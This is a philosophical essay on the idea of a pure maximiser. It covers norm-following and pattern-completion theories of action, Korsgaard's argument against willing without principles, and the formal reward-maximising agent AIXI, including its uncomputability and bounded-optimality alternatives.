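In Lewis, Sugden and Young's accounts, agents still choose the option with the highest expected value, and the past affects them only through what they expect or how they break ties. By the definition used here, they are still pure maximisers. The accounts add a way of forming expectations, which the rule of maximising doesn't supply. A maximiser needs some assumption about how to form expectations to learn anything at all, even that emeralds will stay green. Unlike the colour of emeralds, whether drivers keep left depends partly on what they expect one another to do.

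### Norms beside desires

Other theories change the way of choosing itself. Joseph Heath, in *Following the Rules* (2008), argues that people give weight to norms attached to actions as well as to the outcomes they want. In simplified form, the value of an action *a* is

*V*(*a*) = *N*(*a*) + Σ *P*(*o | a*) × *U*(*o*),

where *N*(*a*) reflects how well the action fits the agent's norms, and the rest is ordinary expected value. If a driver gives keeping left a weight of 0.2 because it is the done thing, left is worth *p* + 0.2 and right is still worth 1 − *p*. She will go left whenever *p* is above 0.4, so even odds are now enough.

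A weight of 0.2 doesn't remove the circle entirely. If she were sure that the other driver was going right, she would go right too, and he might be thinking the same about her. Only a weight above 1 would make her keep left whatever she expected. If the other driver knew this, he could be a pure maximiser and still have a good reason to go left. So one committed rule-follower is enough for the pair to coordinate, but she would keep left even if she expected to hit an oncoming car.

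Like Nozick's smoker, Heath's driver isn't a pure maximiser, because she doesn't judge actions by their expected outcomes alone. Heath also makes a stronger claim, that agents can have beliefs and desires with definite contents only because they take part in a language, which is a practice governed by social norms. If he is right, a maximiser that could reason about another driver's beliefs would already have to follow norms. The rats in Dickinson's experiments are evidence against the broadest form of this claim, because they adjusted their work to the value of a particular drink without any language. Heath could reply that this takes something simpler than beliefs in his sense.

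In *Rational Animals* (2007), Mark Okrent treats instrumentally rational action as goal-directed behaviour that is flexible and can be new, and he thinks some animals without language are capable of it. People are social animals who can also take on roles, such as judge or parent, that come with socially enforced norms. On Okrent's account, pursuing goals is therefore more basic than taking on roles. A creature that only pursued goals would still act, but it couldn't act in the role of a judge.

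*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* (Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2022) gives a comparable evolutionary account. It argues that great apes' ability to reason about means and ends developed together with a newer ability to share intentions, and that this made social norms possible. It compares norms by how many people they cover, how far people follow them for their own sake, and how strongly people want to correct those who break them. Female chimpanzees that join a new group adopt its way of cracking nuts, but copying influential neighbours could explain that. There is little evidence that apes punish others for wrongs done to a third party, whereas children will correct someone who plays a game the wrong way. By these measures, a driver who keeps left only to avoid a crash isn't guided by a norm, though one who is indignant when a stranger drives on the right of an otherwise empty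 road probably is.

### Completing the pattern

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, want to explain how people act without assuming that they maximise anything. They suggest that the human brain contains something like a large language model, a program trained to predict how a text continues. On their account, a person acts by predicting what someone like her would do and then doing it.

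In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. This observation enters a *global workspace*, a temporary store that the whole brain can use, and calls up relevant memories, for example that she is hungry and likes apples. The network then completes the pattern by filling in what Alice does next. The most likely completion is that she eats the apple, so she does, and the episode goes into memory. If she had also remembered that her friend Bob asked her to save him the apple, she would probably have eaten the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have a stronger effect and would come up on many more occasions. She doesn't need a memory to avoid eating a plate, because that knowledge is already built into the network.

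The network can also generate intermediate questions before producing an answer. Someone might list her options, work out the consequences of each and pick the one with the highest expected value. Leibo and colleagues call this Logic A. More often, they think, people ask what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what someone like them does in such a situation. They call this Logic B. People learn both logics and when to use each, rather than having either as a fixed part of the mind.

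Leibo and colleagues define a convention, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, as a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. Their test for whether a driver who goes left is sensitive to the convention is to imagine replacing a share of her memories of people going left with memories of people going right. She is sensitive to it if she becomes more likely to go right as that share grows. Two such drivers have no trouble on the road, because each goes left to continue the pattern and neither has to work out what the other expects.

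A *norm*, in their narrower sense, is behaviour supported by a widespread pattern of approval and disapproval. The theory is meant to explain five general facts about norms.

| Fact | Example | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| They depend on context | Loud talk is fine outdoors and rude in a cinema | The situation and the person's role are part of the pattern she completes |
| Their content is largely arbitrary | Wearing black at funerals | Almost any behaviour can become a precedent, and so can disapproval of almost anything |
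| People mostly follow them automatically | Lowering one's voice indoors | Repetition has built the response into the network, so it takes very few steps |
| They can change fast | In one experiment, a minority of about 25% brought a whole group over to its convention | Everyone who changes adds to the precedents that others follow |
| Approval and disapproval keep them going | Smiles, gossip, prison | A reaction shows everyone who sees or hears of it what is acceptable |

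The explanation of the last fact is the most distinctive. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, your friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave, even though the prime minister doesn't hear you and isn't punished. The theory explains automatic behaviour much as theories of habit do. Someone who has just learned a rule has to recall it before it can affect what she does. With repetition, the rule becomes part of the network, and argument can then hardly change it.

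### Incentives without rewards

Leibo and colleagues claim that pattern completion can explain everything that theorists usually explain by reward or utility, including how people respond to incentives. If a manager's workspace contains the goal of maximising quarterly profits, a network that has learned from a lot of business writing will continue with the sorts of things that raise profits. No part of her has to add up rewards. On this view, maximising is a norm of certain communities. Economists reject papers that break the axioms of expected utility, and a manager who can't produce a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble.

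They also point to research on Hadza bow makers in Tanzania. The bows work well enough to provide most of the meat in the Hadza diet, yet expert makers did not understand some of the trade-offs in the design. Most of those interviewed justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". This is good evidence that people can do something very well without a correct model of why it works. It is weaker evidence about why the Hadza make bows at all, because a man can copy every detail from his elders and still hunt because he wants meat.

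The claim that the theory explains everything that rewards explain is too strong. Balleine's rats pressed a lever less once they had learned that the food it delivered was worth little to them, and they had no culture from which to learn what a rat in their situation does. Leibo and colleagues aim to explain how adults who already belong to a culture behave, and they accept that their theory explains less about how people come to belong to one. But incentives affected animals long before there was any culture. Even Alice's choice starts with hunger, which the theory takes as given.

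A similar problem arises with people. If you offer a stranger £5 or £500 for an odd task that nobody has done before, the network will correctly predict that £500 is more persuasive, because it has learned from countless descriptions of people who wanted money. Those descriptions exist because people respond to incentives. The theory shows how someone could learn this pattern from others, but not why the pattern exists.

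Leibo and colleagues argue that, if the two approaches explain the same things, we should prefer theirs because it is simpler. Rational-choice theory needs a mechanism that maximises and a list of what each person values, while theirs needs only pattern completion. Counting mechanisms is a poor measure of simplicity, though, when the one mechanism contains most of a culture's knowledge. The modeller also has to choose the questions that the actor asks herself and the memories she starts with. In the example, one of those memories is that Alice likes apples, which is a preference written in words. Leibo and colleagues would answer that Alice drew this conclusion from her earlier experience. That may often be true, but a theory of maximising could also let people's values change with experience.

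Their criticism of rational-choice models is still persuasive. Modellers often have to invent the numbers for what people value, and small changes to those numbers can reverse the result. Pattern completion also gives a more natural account of why people keep up a taboo on harmless food, or come to like things merely because they are familiar. It could be right about much of everyday behaviour, even if not all of it.

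A version of outcome devaluation would help show how much. Researchers could teach people a rule that brings some benefit, let them practise it until it was automatic, then remove the benefit and make sure everyone knew. If people kept to the rule only when they had to answer quickly, that would fit the idea that repetition had built it into the network. It would also fit ordinary theories of habit, so the researchers would need to vary something that only Leibo and colleagues expect to matter, such as whether people saw themselves as members of the group that had the rule.

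If people learn to maximise, a pure maximiser would be someone who had learned to use Logic A for everything, including choosing which logic to use. She might do very well in business. But if she met someone exactly like herself on an empty road, and each knew only that the other was the same, they would be in the same position as Gilbert's drivers. To get past each other, at least one would have to stop calculating and do what people usually do.

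## A person who decides each case without any principle

Gilbert's drivers are stuck, but each of them has a rule of taking whichever side has the better expected result. A person could have no rule at all. Suppose a woman wants to visit her brother in hospital but also to stay at home and rest. She decides to go, and she means the decision to cover only this evening and to imply nothing about any other, even one exactly like it. Christine Korsgaard argues in *Self-Constitution* (2009) that nobody can will anything in this way. Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, quotes her name for it, *particularistic willing*, and her description of it as willing something "for exactly this occasion". If she is right, having some general principle is part of what it is to act.

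### Being the author of a movement

In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, Korsgaard (2008) starts by distinguishing an action, which comes from the person as a whole, from a movement such as a sneeze, which comes from some force working in her or on her. Korsgaard prefers a picture she finds in Plato and Kant, in which reason and passion have different jobs, like the offices of a state, to David Hume's picture, in which they fight for control.

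Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, explains the comparison with an example. If a Canadian commentator demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology, only the commentator has demanded it. If the foreign minister does so, Canada has demanded it, because the constitution gives the minister that role. Similarly, when a desire moves someone directly, only part of her has acted, but when she considers the desire and assents to it through reason, she has acted as a whole.

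Animals don't need this procedure. *Book Review. Self-Constitution* (Chappell, 2010) quotes Korsgaard as saying that an animal's instincts are its principles, so it nearly always already knows what to do. A person who notices an impulse to run can ask whether she *should* run, and then she needs a way to answer.

### The argument step by step

The argument against particularistic willing is short in the original. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

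1. A person who is aware of her desires can step back from them, and has to settle which one to act on.
2. If she regards the choice as her own, she must identify with whatever settles it. Otherwise it is just a further force that happened to push the same way as one of the desires, and she is a spectator at their fight.
3. She can identify either with a principle of choice, which also applies to other occasions, or with the particular desire that moves her.
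4. Someone who wills for this occasion only has no such principle, so she can identify only with the desire she is acting on.
5. Nothing then distinguishes her from the desires that come and go in her. She is "a series, a mere heap, of unrelated impulses".
6. A heap of impulses is not the author of any movement, so nobody has willed anything.

Korsgaard considers whether the woman could avoid this problem by saying of each desire in turn, "I am the one who acts on *that*." But if she cannot class the desire with any others, "that" can only mean the one she is acting on now. She is then saying only that she is acting on the desire she is acting on, so she learns nothing about herself.

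This conclusion is weaker than it may seem. A universal principle can be very detailed, so the woman's might be to visit her brother when nobody else has visited him all week and she isn't too ill to travel. It can also be provisional, so she can revise it if she meets a case she had not thought of. But she cannot regard the visit as worth making tonight and deny that it would be worth making on another evening that is the same in every way that matters.

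Korsgaard identifies this requirement with Kant's *categorical imperative*, the principle of acting only on maxims that one could will as universal laws. A *maxim* states an act and its purpose. She treats morality as a further step because it requires principles that all rational beings could act on together. Someone could therefore meet the requirement and still be thoroughly selfish.

### The wanton and the mother

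In a 1971 article, Frankfurt described what he called a *wanton*, someone who has desires but doesn't care which of them moves him to act. One of his examples is a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants to be free of it, but has no preference about which desire he acts on. An unwilling addict, by contrast, wants not to be moved by his desire for the drug. The wanton may still be very good at working out how to get the drug. Frankfurt denied that a wanton is a person in the full sense, but he didn't deny that a wanton acts.

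The woman going to the hospital is not a wanton, because she cares which desire she acts on tonight, though she has no view about any other night. Garnett uses another of Frankfurt's examples to argue that someone like this can act. A mother concludes that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption. When the time comes to sign the papers, she cannot bring herself to, although she has not changed her mind about the reasons. She wants to act on her desire to keep this child, but she need not want other mothers to act on such desires, or want to do so herself with some future child.

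Korsgaard's objection to mental pointing does not seem to apply to this mother, because she knows what type of desire she has. Garnett compares her to a child who wants his blanket. The child knows that it is a blanket, but he would accept no other, even an identical one. Thinking of a desire in general terms does not commit anyone to a general policy about it.

Garnett also asks why only a principle can represent a person, since someone may identify just as closely with a desire about her desires. Korsgaard could say that further reflection would lead the person to see this desire as one more force in her. But the person could step back from a principle in the same way. Korsgaard's answer to the threat of endless stepping back is that the principles that are part of choosing itself need no further principle behind them. Garnett points out that Korsgaard cannot use this answer here, because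 her argument is meant to show that choosing involves principles at all.

These objections seem to refute the claim that no one can act even once without a principle. They do less to show that someone could live like this all the time. The mother makes one exception in a life that otherwise has plenty of principles, and "heap" would be a fairer description of someone who had none.

### The maximiser's principle

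A pure maximiser has a principle, and Korsgaard thinks even people with far less demanding rules have one. In her view, someone who does whatever she is inclined to do, simply because she is inclined to do it, has the universal principle of treating her inclinations as reasons. Chappell counts acting on every passing whim as particularistic willing, but Korsgaard counts it as such only if the person has no such policy.

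Her example of someone with the policy is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study, feels restless and goes for a walk. He goes into a shop for a book he saw in the window, but before he finds it he meets a friend and agrees to have a beer. The noisy bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without the beer, in too much pain to study. A maximiser might have foreseen the headache, and if Jeremy's principle is enough to make him an agent, the maximiser's should be too.

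The maximiser is not a heap of unrelated impulses, even if one objects that it only conforms to its rule and has never accepted it. The argument begins with someone who can step back from her desires. A maximiser that cannot do this is like Korsgaard's animals, whose instincts already serve as their principles. If it can step back, it would judge its rule by the expected results of keeping it, and would usually keep it.

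Korsgaard thinks something is wrong with Jeremy. But if good principles are part of acting at all, she needs to explain how people can act badly. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, finds this difficulty in neo-Kantian theories generally. Korsgaard compares an action to a house, which is still a house when its roof leaks, but a worse one. Some principles unify a person better than others, and Jeremy's leaves him in conflict with himself.

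Garnett replies that this is a new kind of unity and needs a new argument. The original argument shows at most that an agent must have *some* principle, and Jeremy has one. Things can also lack one kind of unity without being defective. A republic divides its powers by design, and Frank Gehry designed his house in Santa Monica so that its parts would clash.

*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* also retells Jeremy's evening with better motives. In this version, the book is a rare edition his father would love, and the friend is someone he hopes to win over. Each change of plan is reasonable, but he still gets nothing done, so bad luck can produce the same evening as a bad principle. A maximiser with steady values would be fairly well unified by most standards, except that it would not treat its past resolutions as binding.

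### Whether a unified agent could be a consequentialist

Cummiskey accepts Korsgaard's account of agency and asks why a unified agent could not be a *consequentialist*, someone who judges acts by how much good they bring about. A pure maximiser may value only its own comfort, so it need not be a consequentialist, but it too chooses the act that brings about the most of what it values. The consequentialist's principle applies on every occasion. If everyone adopted it, they would promote the good more effectively, so willing it as a universal law would not defeat its purpose.

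Korsgaard's resistance comes from her view of what an action is. John Stuart Mill thought that the function of an action is to bring something about. Korsgaard rejects this view, though she grants that it leads naturally to judging actions by their results. For her, an action consists of both an act and the purpose for which someone does it. Visiting a brother to comfort him is a different action from visiting him to get into his will, even if both visits cheer him up equally. On her view, a person has to justify doing this act for this purpose, and sometimes the purpose is to do the act for its own sake.

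Cummiskey answers that this only stops consequentialism from being the default view. It leaves open what makes a purpose a good reason for an act, and a consequentialist can offer a theory of that. This seems right, since the maximiser also acts for purposes, though it would be indifferent between two acts with the same expected results.

Korsgaard also argues that usefulness cannot be a person's most basic principle when she is thinking. Someone who tries to believe whatever is most useful must first find out what is most useful, and for that she needs the truth. Cummiskey replies that this concerns how people make decisions, not what makes an act right. The pure maximiser can avoid the problem more easily, because its formula selects acts and takes its beliefs as given. It might take a pill that would make it falsely cheerful, but it would base that decision on its honest estimate of the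 results.

Korsgaard also objects that maximising any overall good is a substantive aim, which the form of reasoning alone cannot supply. Cummiskey points out that Kant thought reason itself requires certain ends, including other people's happiness, so correct reasoning might still lead to something to maximise. He adds that Korsgaard's two imperatives give no way to choose between competing permissible ends, such as visiting a brother and getting some rest. A maximiser could make that choice directly from its values.

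### Whether preferences need a norm

Another line of argument concerns how a preference leads to an action. Suppose an agent prefers being healthy to being ill and believes that it will be healthy only if it exercises. It does not yet follow that the agent *ought* to exercise. A further preference for satisfying its preferences would not help, because acting on that preference would require the same step from wanting to doing. Korsgaard and other rationalists conclude that even an agent that cares only about its preferences relies on a norm that does not come from them, namely that one ought to take the means to one's ends.

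Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, distinguishes this norm from the particular advice it supports. "You ought to exercise" applies only to people who have made health their end, while the principle of taking the means to the ends one wills applies to every rational being, whatever it wants. She says *willing* an end, rather than wanting it, because people want many things they have decided not to pursue. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, agrees that merely desiring something does not require anyone to take the means to it. For Korsgaard, to will an end is to set oneself to cause it, which includes setting oneself to use the means.

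Her earlier paper *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* makes the bolder claim that nobody is required to take the means to their ends unless other norms tell them which ends to adopt. Kant imagined a being that reasons perfectly about how to get the greatest sum of what it is inclined towards, without suspecting that there is a moral law. This being is very nearly a pure maximiser, and Kant thought it possible. Korsgaard thinks he was mistaken because, in her view, the hypothetical and categorical imperatives both come from being the cause of one's own actions. Kong (2012) criticises the idea of a common source as an interpretation of Kant in *The normative source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives*. Even if Korsgaard is right, the being already has a universal principle of pursuing the greatest sum. To find fault with the being, she would also need her further argument from having a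 principle to being moral.

Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, denies that there is any such norm. He thinks a command of reason must be one that people can disobey and can reasonably be expected to follow. It is not reasonable to expect people to take the means to whatever they desire. Someone may value world peace and believe that the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. A man who intends to give his wife a sapphire ring, but can get one only by stealing it, doesn't have to steal it, because he can give up the plan. Finlay arrives at a better version, which requires people either to intend what they believe is necessary for their end or to stop intending the end.

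Finlay then argues that nobody can disobey this. Suppose a man wants to avoid treading on a kitten in the dark and believes he must turn on the light to see it. As long as he intends to see the kitten, his efforts are directed at turning on the light. This will also startle the fish, but he isn't aiming at that. If he knowingly leaves the light off, he no longer intends to see the kitten, though he may still wish he could. Similarly, a smoker who resolves never to smoke again and then knowingly lights up has abandoned or changed the resolution. "If you want this, you should do that" is useful information, but on Finlay's view it is never a command to pursue what people are already pursuing.

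Korsgaard can reply that an attempt to will something may fail, just as an attempt to build a house may. In earlier work she also argued that willing an end means committing oneself to it on other occasions, so someone who gives way to every difficulty or temptation never really wills anything. Finlay answers that this would only forbid giving way every time, so a person could still give way often. And a parent who resolved as a child never to make her own children eat vegetables isn't irrational if she makes her daughter eat them.

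The driver who forgot the milk is a harder case for Finlay, because she knew where the shop was. He suggests that such lapses are failures of memory, or that the person does not really have the intention at that moment. The second suggestion is hard to accept, since she would say she forgot her plan, not that she dropped it. But she needed only a reminder, which fits his view that people need information about means, not orders to take them.

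By definition, a pure maximiser cannot fail to take the option it values most, so its rule may be a description of what it does rather than a norm it follows. Dickinson's rats also combined what they wanted with what they knew about the lever, and nobody supposes they consulted a norm first. Korsgaard could fairly answer that this explains why the rats pressed the lever, not why they should have. But then the argument is about what justifies a maximiser's choices, and it does not show that a maximiser without the norm would be unable to choose.

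### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard's theory is a form of *constitutivism*, which Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, describes as the hope of grounding norms in what is constitutive of action and agency. In *Agency, shmagency* (2006), he had made the well-known objection that even if agents must follow certain norms, someone can ask why she should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks the feature that gives rise to the norms. Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, explains the point with chess. Chess players must follow the rules of chess, but that gives nobody a reason to play chess instead of "shmess", a game with slightly different rules.

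The usual reply is that people can choose to stop playing chess but cannot choose to stop being agents, because choosing not to act is itself an action. Leffler agrees that becoming a shmagent would be self-defeating for an agent, but says the reply ignores shmagents who are considering whether to become agents. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that the objection is weaker than people think, because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from.

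Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, rejects the demand for a further reason to be an agent, arguing that agency could give agents reasons without one. This is plausible, since a mother has reasons to feed her child whether or not she had any reason to become a mother. But the reply helps Korsgaard only if the kind of agency people cannot escape is the kind that requires principles. People may be unable to avoid wanting things and acting on those wants, but that is much less than she needs. Even if someone proved that a pure maximiser was only a shmagent, the maximiser would have no reason to change its choices unless being an agent had better results.

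### Staying on track without an ideal

Constitutive arguments may also have no single subject. *Nature, Agency, and the Nature of Agency* discusses Elijah Millgram's "pluralism about action" as a view that would make such arguments either trivial or dependent on switching between senses of "agent". In *Bounded Agency*, Millgram (2019) includes Korsgaard among the philosophers who describe an ideal agent and treat real agents as falling short of it. He thinks these philosophers should give up the ideal.

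He looks for an agent's ability to stay on track. A gust of wind or a group of children may stop a ball he kicks across a car park towards his car, but if he walks there himself, he will go round the children. Different kinds of agent stay on track in different surroundings. A courtier who cares only about his rank has nothing left to aim for when a revolution abolishes the aristocracy. Someone who lives by plans does badly in a failed state, where no plan works for long. Someone who does more of whatever feels good can find new goals when the old ones lapse, but may become addicted to nicotine.

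An ideal agent would have to change from one kind of agent to another as its surroundings changed. Millgram doubts this makes sense, because the goals that tied it to its mission might disappear in the process. He does not discuss Korsgaard's idea of unity directly, but his examples count against making it the measure of agency. A politician, for example, may serve his constituents for decades by regularly changing his goals and even his principles. The pure maximiser is no better as an ideal, since Millgram thinks hardly anyone's preferences are orderly enough to give them a utility function to maximise.

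By Millgram's standard, the woman visiting her brother could count as an agent without having any principle, depending on how long her "occasion" lasts. If her decision covers the whole evening, she will find another bus if the first one doesn't come. If it covers only the present moment, she may get off at the next stop because she likes the look of a café, and will reach the hospital only by luck.

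## AIXI, a mathematical agent that only maximises expected reward

AIXI is an imaginary agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter first described in 2000. It always takes the action with the highest expected reward, and it has no drives, habits or resolutions that could interfere. It is probably the closest thing to a pure maximiser that anyone has defined exactly.

### How AIXI chooses

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, has the agent and its surroundings take turns. The agent acts, and the surroundings send back an observation and a reward, which is a number. Write *h* for the history so far, *a* for the next action, and *x* for the observation and reward *r* that follow it. The most that AIXI can expect to earn from now on is

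*V*(*h*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *P*(*x* | *h*, *a*) × [*r* + *V*(*hax*)],

where *hax* is the history with the new action and observation added. *V* is zero after the last turn. AIXI takes the action that gives the maximum.

AIXI has no description of its environment in advance, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. Each program is a complete hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions. A program *ℓ* bits long starts with a weight of 2<sup>−*ℓ*</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler hypotheses count for more. AIXI discards any program that does not reproduce its history. *P*(*x* | *h*, *a*) is then the share of the remaining weight held by programs that respond to *a* with *x*.

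Suppose AIXI can press a lever or pull a chain, and only two programs still fit its history, though in reality infinitely many would. Both programs give a reward of 0.5 whenever AIXI presses the lever. The first program, which is 10 bits long, never gives a reward for pulling the chain. The second, which is 12 bits long, gives a reward of 1 every time. The first program has four times the weight of the second, so AIXI assigns a 20% probability to the chain producing a reward. With one turn left, the expected reward is 0.5 for the lever and 0.2 for the chain, so AIXI presses the lever.

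With *n* turns left, pressing the lever every time has an expected reward of 0.5*n*. If AIXI tries the chain first, there is a 20% chance that it earns *n* and an 80% chance that it loses one turn and goes back to the lever. The expected reward is then 0.6*n* − 0.4, which is more than 0.5*n* if more than four turns remain. AIXI therefore tries the chain when it has enough turns left to benefit from what it learns. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes more generally that exploring can have a high expected reward for AIXI because it reduces uncertainty.

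This calculation depends on the order of the steps in the formula. AIXI averages over what the chain might do, because it can't control that. It then picks the best next action for each possibility, because it will have seen what the chain did before it has to act. The full formula alternates between picking the best action and averaging until the last turn.

AIXI's history affects its choices only by ruling out programs, so it uses the past only as evidence. AIXI does not choose what counts as a reward. Hutter explains that people will eventually make up the agent's environment and will want to dictate what is good. O'Brien could therefore still call AIXI a site where behaviour occurs rather than the source of that behaviour.

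Hutter argued that AIXI was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. *From AGI to ASI* explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns more reward on average across all computable worlds, with simpler worlds given more weight. It can still do badly in a particular world. Hutter describes two worlds in which the first action leads either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. The action that leads to heaven in one world leads to hell in the other, so no agent can be sure of doing well in both.

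AIXI's behaviour also depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose it can collect a reward only once, and the reward grows by 1 every turn. If AIXI always looked exactly five turns ahead, it would always plan to collect the reward five turns later, and so would never collect it. Like Ainslie's smoker, it would abandon its plan without having learned anything new. Fixing the last turn in advance solves the problem.

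### Why no computer can run it

To weigh the programs, AIXI would have to know which ones reproduce its history. Some programs run for ever without producing their next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the programs that never finish. A weaker goal is for a computer to give provisional answers that eventually become right, even if nobody can tell when. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this too is impossible for AIXI as Hutter originally defined it, with an unlimited future.

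One obstacle to computing AIXI's best action is that if the estimated values of two actions keep getting closer, further calculation may never show whether they are equal. The other is that the original definition of value assumes that the agent survives for ever. A computer can approach the answer if the agent uses a different definition and accepts an action within a small margin of the best, but there is still no general way to know when the computer has found it.

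Even with a short list of programs, planning soon takes a lot of computation. With 10 possible actions and 10 possible observations, each turn multiplies the number of possible sequences by 100. The table is based on a computer that checks a million sequences per second.

| Turns ahead | Sequences | Time for one decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 seconds |
| 3 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 5 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours |
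| 10 | 10<sup>20</sup> | 3.2 million years |

Hutter also designed a finite version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of up to *l* bits that run for up to *t* steps. It needs about *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup> steps per turn. If *l* is 100, roughly the length of a dozen typed letters, and *t* is a million, a machine that performs 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second would need about 40 billion years to choose each action.

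### Acting well without a full plan

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes an agent that looks for a good action within limited resources instead of working through every sequence. Other designs drop the search, including Self-AIXI, which is discussed in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). Self-AIXI predicts its own later behaviour as well as the world's, and takes the action that looks best if it then behaves as predicted. People arguably plan this way, since they make plans without knowing what they will end up doing.

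The drawback is that if Self-AIXI has acted badly in the past, it may expect to act badly in the future. Suppose going up gives a reward of 1, while going down gives nothing the first time and 10 the second time in a row. An agent that has nearly always gone up might expect to go up next time with a probability of 95%. Its expected reward over two turns would then be 1.95 for going up now and only 1.45 for going down, so it would go up again. AIXI would go down twice and get 10. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that Self-AIXI does not always come to behave like AIXI. It can get stuck in something like a habit even though it maximises expected reward at every step.

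*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, an agent that uses the results of its earlier actions to predict how much reward will follow each action, without planning or simulating the world. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible behaviour, provided that its hypotheses include the truth about the reward its own actions will bring. No agent that chooses without randomness, including AIXI, can have this guarantee in every computable world.

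AIQI's predictions resemble the stored values that compete with planning in animals, but AIQI recalculates them from its whole history each time. Its most accurate way of predicting rewards might also contain a model of the world. The proof therefore shows that an agent can do well without explicit planning, but not that it can do well without any information about consequences. Because AIQI sometimes acts at random, it is not quite a pure maximiser.

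### Deciding how long to think

AIXI doesn't need to weigh whether a calculation is worthwhile, because its thinking takes no time and isn't one of its actions. A finite agent's thinking is an action, and it uses time and other resources. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, quotes the statistician Leonard Savage on a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory requires her to act on everything that follows from what she knows, so she would have to compute the digit even if doing so cost more than she could win.

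In an example of Lipman's, an agent can take $100 or a prize that is worth $200 if a particular 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. If he thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, both options are worth $100. Finding out first would raise his expected winnings to $150, so it is worth up to $50 to him. But he may not know what the calculation would cost or whether his computer can do it. He could investigate that too, or buy a book on algorithms, but he would also have to decide whether each of these steps is worth its cost.

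The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the idea that acting intelligently always means thinking first. People can think well or badly, so thinking is also an act that can be intelligent. If every intelligent act needed an intelligent thought before it, that thought would need another, and nobody could start. A reasoner that had to deliberate about whether to deliberate would be stuck in the same way.

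People avoid Ryle's regress because they can do some things intelligently without thinking about them first. This doesn't settle how long an agent should think, because one that simply stops may have stopped too early. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) points out that people stop all the time and asks what makes stopping rational.

Lipman models the regress mathematically. He starts with a set of actions and the agent's uncertainty about them, then adds every procedure for reducing that uncertainty. The agent is uncertain about those procedures too, so Lipman adds procedures for choosing among them, and so on. He looks for a *fixed point*, a set of options that already includes every way of thinking further about those options.

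The finite levels are generally not enough. A procedure at level five can deal only with uncertainty from lower levels, but once every finite level is in place, a new procedure can draw on all of them in turn. Lipman therefore uses transfinite numbers to continue the sequence beyond the finite levels. He proves that the sequence eventually stops growing if there is some limit on how much a single computation can reveal.

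This sequence is the economist's way of listing everything the agent could do, including thinking more, and the agent doesn't have to go through it. The agent takes the option that seems best to it, and it may be badly wrong. Lipman shows that economists can consistently describe a limited agent as choosing the best procedure it perceives, but he does not offer the agent a way to find a good one.

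Lipman also assumes that agents always do what seems best to them, and asks what else could explain their behaviour. Habit is one answer. Adams's overtrained rats kept pressing the lever for pellets they no longer wanted, and the driver drove past the shop although she would have stopped if she had remembered the milk. Lipman could say that the driver did not see stopping as an option at that moment, but it is harder to say what seemed good to the rats about pressing.

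In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) objects that each extra level takes more effort to think about and soon adds little, so the higher levels are barely relevant to the problems limited agents face. He also reports that Philippe Mongin found a solution only when the agent's procedure leads to the same action whatever the world is like. Such an agent would ignore all evidence, much as a creature of pure habit might.

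### Choosing a program instead of an act

The statistician I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should count the cost of thinking when it maximises, and called this *type II rationality*. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian went further in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) by applying the maximising to the agent's program rather than to each act. A program is *bounded optimal* if it does at least as well as any other program that could run on the same machine, given the environments it is likely to face. In symbols, it is the program

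*p*\* = arg max<sub>*p*</sub> *EU*(*p*, *M*, *E*),

where *M* is the machine, *E* is the set of environments and *p* ranges over the programs that *M* can run.

Suppose a game allows one second per move, and a slow machine needs ten seconds to find the best one. A program that always looks for the best move will lose every game on time, while one that plays passable moves from memory will win some. The second program is bounded optimal if no other program does better on that machine. Russell and Subramanian show how to find bounded optimal programs for one class of designs. They also define a looser standard, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would match the original machine's best program on hard problems.

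This stops the regress because the program doesn't need a justification for its method of choosing moves. It can look up a move without first calculating whether to look it up. Something still has to compare the programs. A designer can do this in advance on a faster computer, but an agent that tried to do it during the game would run out of time.

### Habits a maximiser would want

Someone who thinks agents ultimately care only about outcomes can welcome these arguments. In a fairly stable world, many actions have much the same effects every time. Boiling pond water usually prevents illness, and cheating a neighbour usually ends badly. An agent that began by calculating everything would save time by remembering such results, and would end up with something like habits and rules. People also often give up a custom when they see it no longer does any good, which suggests they never valued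 it for its own sake.

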